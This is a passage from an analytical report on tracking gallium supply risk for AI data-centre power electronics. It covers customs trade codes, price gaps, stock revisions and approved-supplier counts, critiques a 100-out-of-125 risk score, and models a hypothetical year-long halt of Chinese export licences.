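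| Devices | Approved suppliers per part, counted as separate factories | Power-supply makers' parts lists, revised with each design | The makers and some customers | Factories that share one gallium refiner |
| Devices | Lead times for silicon, SiC and GaN chips, in weeks | Distributors' quotes, continuous | Buyers, with some reports in the trade press | Double orders |
| Converters | GaN content, in square millimetres or milligrams per megawatt | Nobody collects it | Nobody | Custom designs, if researchers relied on a sample |
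| Converters and grid equipment | Order backlog, in months of output | Company reports, quarterly | Anyone, but usually in dollars | Orders that buyers will cancel |
| Grid equipment | Lead times for transformers and turbines, in weeks | Industry surveys, quarterly at best | Subscribers, with public summaries | Production slots that large buyers have reserved |
| Finished sites | Capacity with power, in megawatts | Satellite trackers and utilities, irregular | Partly public | Halls that have power but few processors |
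| Finished sites | Accelerators with and without power | Operators' inventories, continuous | Each operator, for its own chips | Chips that suppliers have yet to deliver |

### Licences, customs figures and trade codes

Changes in the law are easy to follow but can be a poor guide to trade. China's direct shipments of gallium to the United States had already stopped when it banned them in December 2024. Fastmarkets' *China’s tighter gallium, germanium export controls* reports that some traders therefore expected the ban to make little difference.

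China does not regularly publish its licensing decisions, but other governments could ask their own companies when they applied, for how much gallium, and when they got an answer. The share of applications approved within three months would be a good indicator. *China's gallium exports*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, reports that exports to Germany, Japan and South Korea resumed within two to three months of the August 2023 controls. A gap of that length may just be paperwork, but a longer one suggests that officials are refusing or ignoring applications. Japan's gap in 2026 lasted more than three months. Jennings and Nurmamat report that Japan received no gallium in January or February, compared with 8,007 kilograms in the same months of 2025, and shipments resumed only in May.

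Public customs figures are easy to misread. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* says that China's exports of unwrought gallium fell 94% in 2025. But the *Gallium Industry Annual Report 2025* from Asian Metal, the commercial data firm that the USGS relies on, says that China's gallium metal exports rose 20.6% that year.

Trade codes probably explain the contradiction. Customs offices record unwrought metal, such as raw ingots, separately from wrought metal, which has been worked further. Asian Metal's *Monthly Gallium Market Report Jan 2026* (2026) shows wrought exports in December 2025 were 130% higher than a year earlier. Other reports also fit poorly with a near-total halt. Japan's 8 tonnes in early 2025 and the 15 tonnes that AsiaOne reported for October total 23 tonnes. If all of that were unwrought and exports had fallen 94%, China would have exported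 more than 380 tonnes in 2024, over twice its net exports in 2022. An analyst should therefore add the figures for both codes before concluding that trade has stopped.

Comparing countries is harder because trade codes are standard worldwide only to the first six digits, which group unwrought gallium with indium, niobium and several other metals. The United States uses longer codes with separate entries for gallium metal and gallium arsenide wafers, but Schnebele lists none for gallium nitride wafers. USGS consumption figures also combine wafers of gallium nitride, gallium arsenide and gallium phosphide.

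Further along the supply chain, trade statistics no longer identify gallium. International trade codes classify transistors by power rating, regardless of material, and the code for static converters covers both phone chargers and server power supplies. Import counts therefore don't show whether power supplies contain any GaN, or whether Innoscience made it.

Researchers could fill part of this gap by buying the most common server power supplies, opening them and measuring the area of the GaN chips inside. Dividing that area by each unit's rated power would give GaN chip area per megawatt, a figure governments could also ask manufacturers to declare. Even a sample of ten models would be better evidence than the single EPC design behind the estimate of 11 kilograms of gallium per gigawatt.

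Tracking metal that passes through third countries requires a different calculation. For a country with no primary production, an analyst can subtract gallium imports and recycled gallium from the sum of exports and domestic use. Anything left over came from stocks or from imports that customs did not record as gallium. But few countries report how much they recycle, and refining Chinese metal may change its recorded origin. An analyst cannot complete the calculation for the United States because Schnebele has no figure for U.S. exports.

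A regular public tracker would still help. Silverado (2026), a Washington think tank, uses Chinese customs data to compare rare-earth shipments to each country with their historical range. Its magnet data have a similar weakness, since they show total exports but not magnet types. A gallium version could report both metal codes every month and flag any regular buyer that has received nothing for three months.

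### What the price gap measures

Argus, a price-reporting firm, assesses the European gallium price twice a week (*Gallium price assessments*) and also publishes Chinese prices for two purities. In May 2026 Argus put the price of 99.99% gallium outside China at $2,300 to $2,500 a kilogram. Two months earlier, Trading Economics (2026) put the price inside China at 1,975 yuan, or about $280 at seven yuan to the dollar.

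The price gap of about $2,100 per kilogram is roughly what permission to export is worth, before transport and duty. It is also what a smuggler stands to gain, so twenty kilograms of gallium, which would fill less than four litres, would bring in about $42,000. If large amounts were leaving China, competition among sellers should narrow the gap, so a wide gap suggests that licensed exports and smuggling are not meeting demand.

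The purity behind a price quote also matters. *High-Purity Gallium Prices Surge in Europe* (2026), from the Chinese metals data firm SMM, reports a price of about $2,350 a kilogram in late May for gallium of at least 99.9999% purity. That is no more than Argus's price for the less pure metal two weeks earlier. If both quotes are accurate, European buyers were short of gallium itself rather than refining capacity.

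Gallium prices on free websites need checking. Trading Economics lists a record of 45,309 yuan a kilogram in January 2024, about 23 times the price it lists for March 2026. This is almost certainly an error, because prices inside China were only a few hundred dollars a kilogram in 2023 and 2024.

### Stocks that change after publication

Stocks are easier to interpret as weeks of use than as tonnes, because three tonnes could last one buyer a year and another a week. The calculation is

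$$w = \frac{52\,S}{d},$$

where $S$ is the stock and $d$ is annual use. For US consumers at the end of 2025, it gives about nine weeks.

The US figure for gallium stocks held by consumers is published too late to serve as a warning, and later revisions can reverse its trend. The USGS data sheet of January 2025 showed these stocks falling from 2,780 kilograms at the end of 2022 to 2,700 at the end of 2024. A year later, Schnebele revised the 2024 figure to 3,410, which changed the trend from a slow decline to a rise. The revision also added two weeks to the estimate of how long the stocks would last.

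Monthly data on Chinese producers are more timely. Asian Metal's annual report puts their stocks at about 110 tonnes at the end of 2025, or six weeks of output. Rising stocks could mean that exports have stopped. Asian Metal's *Monthly Gallium Market Report Apr 2026* (2026) shows a 65% increase in stocks in April, when China exported only three kilograms.

A fall in exports probably doesn't explain all of that increase. If producers held about 100 tonnes at the end of March, they added 65 tonnes in a month, but China exported only about 15 tonnes in October 2025. Chinese customers must also have bought less, or traders must have returned metal to producers. This indicator is useful only alongside exports and prices.

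### Approved parts, backlogs and idle processors

To gauge a buyer's choice of 650-volt GaN transistors, an analyst should count only parts that the manufacturer has tested in the actual design, and count two brands from one factory as a single source. Counting every company that sells such a transistor would overstate the buyer's choices. Intal and Ebong explain that devices with the same voltage and current ratings can differ in the control voltage they need, the charge they store and how well they shed heat.

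The most useful summary would be the number of megawatts that depend on a part with only one approved factory. Governments could collect this figure confidentially from the few firms that make most server power supplies, then publish totals without revealing any firm's design.

Listed companies publish their order backlogs, but these need converting into years of work. Golden reports that Siemens Energy has a $158 billion order book. If the company delivered $45 billion of equipment and services a year, that would be about three and a half years of work. Golden also says some turbine models are sold out for seven years, so a company-wide average can hide a longer wait for the product that is delaying a site.

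Nobody publishes how many accelerators lack power. Outsiders can estimate it by dividing the capacity of powered halls by the power each accelerator needs, then subtracting that from deliveries. Suppose a company has received 400,000 NVIDIA B200s and has 700 megawatts of powered halls. If each B200 needs 2.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the company can run 280,000 and the other 120,000 are idle. If each needs 2 kilowatts, 50,000 are idle.

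The number of processors a site can run depends even more on their type. One hundred megawatts would run about 40,000 B200s, or 76,000 H100s by the design load that Newkirk and colleagues use. The IEA says operators fill data centres gradually and often request larger grid connections than they need at first. A site's grid connection therefore limits how many processors it can run, but is a poor estimate of how many are working.

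The public learned about Amazon's stored racks only from internal emails. Governments could ask large operators each quarter how many processors they have received, how many are installed and how many are running. They could also ask which missing item is holding up each idle group, which would distinguish a transformer shortage from a shortage of power supplies. The IEA has called for technology companies to disclose more about their energy use, but energy use alone would not show which item is missing.

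### Why gallium scores 100 out of 125

Golden's risk score uses a US Department of Energy framework that multiplies ratings out of five for threat, vulnerability and consequence. Golden rates gallium export restrictions 5 for threat, meaning an annual probability above 35%, and 5 for vulnerability, meaning severe disruption lasting weeks to months in something production depends on. The consequence rating is 4, meaning a loss that affects 15 to 35% of production and puts major contracts at risk, which gives a risk score of 100.

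We can also work out the ratings behind the other scores. A SiC substrate shortage scores 64, so if its three ratings are whole numbers, each must be 4. A Taiwan Strait crisis scores 50 with the maximum ratings for vulnerability and consequence, so its threat rating must be 2.

Golden gave gallium a high consequence rating for a super cascode switch used in long-distance power transmission. Engineers usually build such switches from SiC transistors, which contain no gallium, so the rating is puzzling even for the switch, and it does not apply to data centres.

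The table tests the score for AI computing, assuming that a rating of 1 means a disruption affects less than 5% of production or lasts only days.

| Case | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden's grid switch | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| All AI computing, with replacements that cost up to 2% of capacity | 5 | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| The same, with replacement designs already approved | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
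| One power-supply maker with no stock and no approved replacement | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 |

With threat and vulnerability both rated 5, each point of consequence adds 25 to gallium's score. Gallium would score 75 at a consequence rating of 3 and still rank above SiC substrates, but at a rating of 2 it would score 50 and fall below them. So the ranking depends on whether buyers can use something else.

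Low volume makes it cheap to stockpile gallium. A maker that holds a year's supply would lose no production in a cut lasting weeks or months, so its vulnerability and consequence ratings would both fall to 1 and its score to 5. Low volume does not reduce the consequence by itself, because a factory without gallium stops whether it is short of 11 kilograms or 11 tonnes.

Multiplying ratings also hides differences between events that receive the same rating. A consequence rating of 5 could presumably mean losing 36% of production or all of it. A war over Taiwan would cut off most advanced AI processors, so its score of 50 does not show that it is only half as serious for AI as a gallium ban.

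European officials and chip companies are developing a method that uses more meaningful units. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) plots each risk by its estimated impact in millions of euros and by the resources needed to address it. The estimates could still be wrong, but they let an official compare a loss in euros with the cost of preventing it.

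### If China stopped gallium licences for a year

Suppose China grants no gallium export licences to any country for 52 weeks from 1 March 2027, but keeps selling finished transistors. To make the case harsh, assume that GaN makers outside China cannot buy recycled metal or outbid anyone else for existing stocks. They and their customers have these supplies:

- Nine weeks of gallium metal, the same cover that US consumers had at the end of 2025.
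- Four weeks of trimethylgallium.
- Twelve weeks of wafers and chips in production.
- Eight weeks of finished transistors at distributors and power-supply makers.

Only the metal figure comes from published data. The other three are assumptions, since companies do not report them.

| Week | Event | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Applications go unanswered | Exporters and their customers |
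| 1–3 | The European price rises | Argus subscribers |
| 5 | Chinese producers report larger stocks | Asian Metal subscribers |
| 7 | Customs data show no exports in March | Anyone |
| 9 | Metal stocks run out | The firms affected |
| 13 | Reactors stop | The firms affected |
| 16 | Customs data show a third month without exports | Anyone |
| 25 | Factories ship their last transistors | The firms affected and their customers |
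| 33 | Power-supply makers run out | The firms affected and their customers |
| 52 | Licences resume | Exporters and their customers |
| 68 | Factories ship transistors made from new gallium | The firms affected and their customers |

Unanswered applications would be the earliest sign, but outsiders would probably see a price change first. Prices also react to rumours, so an analyst would wait for customs data. Nurmamat reported that China published its May 2026 figures on 20 June, so the March 2027 figures should appear in week 7. A halt that began in January would take longer to show up because China releases January and February figures together.

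Waiting for a third empty month would delay confirmation until week 16. By then the reactors would already have stopped, but power-supply makers would still have 17 weeks of cover. The USGS estimate of stocks at the end of 2027 would not arrive until early 2028, when the year was almost over.

The delay to computing depends on how many sites need the missing transistors. Suppose developers planned to add 20 gigawatts at a steady rate during the year, about twice what will probably open in 2026. Suppose also that a fifth of this capacity relied on GaN transistors from outside China with no approved replacement. If manufacturers started redesigning their power supplies at once and took a year, the shortage would last from week 33 to week 52.

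A site due at the start of that gap would wait 19 weeks, and one due at the end would hardly wait at all. If all the delayed sites opened as soon as the replacement arrived, the computing lost would be

$$L = \frac{r\,s\,g^2}{2},$$

where $r$ is planned capacity per week, $s$ is the share affected and $g$ is the length of the gap. With 0.385 gigawatts a week, a fifth affected and a 19-week gap, about 1.5 gigawatts would open an average of nine and a half weeks late. The loss is about 14 gigawatt-weeks, or 0.27 gigawatt-years. Manufacturers would need time to catch up, so the true loss would be somewhat larger.

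If no one redesigned anything, the gap would last from week 33 to week 68. About 2.7 gigawatts of capacity would open an average of four months late, a loss of 0.9 gigawatt-years. Redesign would come too late to help if manufacturers waited until week 52 to order silicon chips, because these already take nine to 12 months to arrive.

The most likely delay is close to zero, because the assumption that GaN makers cannot outbid other buyers for gallium is unrealistic. Four gigawatts of computing need about 44 kilograms of gallium, or 1.3% of what US consumers held at the end of 2025. At $2,400 a kilogram, that gallium would cost about $106,000.

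At October's B200 rental price, a loss of 0.27 gigawatt-years would mean about $5.6 billion in lost rent. Data-centre companies could pay a thousand times the market price for gallium and still spend far less than that. They would fail to get it only if governments reserved the remaining supply for weapons makers, or if nobody recognised the problem before the reactors stopped.

If China also stopped exporting finished GaN transistors, a power-supply maker that relied on Innoscience would have only its eight weeks of finished parts to use. If a replacement took a year, the gap would last 44 weeks instead of 19. For the same share of new computing, the loss would be more than five times as large, because it grows with the square of the gap. The number of approved suppliers for each part would then be a better guide to the danger than any gallium statistic.

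### Common misreadings

Market share alone does not measure dependence. China has a 99% share of primary gallium supply, but a data centre's dependence also varies with how much gallium it needs and what replacements are available. A buyer can also depend on a supplier that has competitors. Honda's factory stopped even though several companies made chips similar to Nexperia's.

A price spike does not prove a physical shortage. SMM describes an acute shortage outside China, but CSIS acknowledges that some of the price rise could come from companies building stockpiles. In such a small market, a few anxious buyers can move the price. Falling stocks at factories, lower gallium use and idle production lines would be stronger evidence of a shortage. However, reported US gallium use rose slightly in 2025 while prices climbed.

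Percentage changes can mislead when the starting figure is tiny. If exports rose from three kilograms in April 2026 to 300 kilograms in a later month, the increase would be 9,900%, but the new figure would be only about 2% of the October 2025 total.

Announced gallium plants do not yet add to supply. 观察者网 reports an S&P Global forecast that eight announced projects could raise gallium supply outside China from about 5 tonnes to 386 tonnes by 2030 if they all go smoothly. Reuters calculated from S&P's data that countries outside China would still need Chinese gallium for about 65% of their demand.

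That 65% depends on a demand forecast that is as uncertain as the plants. S&P starts from about 700 tonnes at the end of 2026 and assumes growth of 12% a year, which implies demand outside China of about 1,100 tonnes in 2030, more than the world's estimated output in 2025. If foreign factories need only about 180 tonnes of new metal a year, which was the export rate in October 2025, the same growth would bring demand to about 280 tonnes by 2030. The eight projects could then meet all of it, even if they produced a quarter less than planned.
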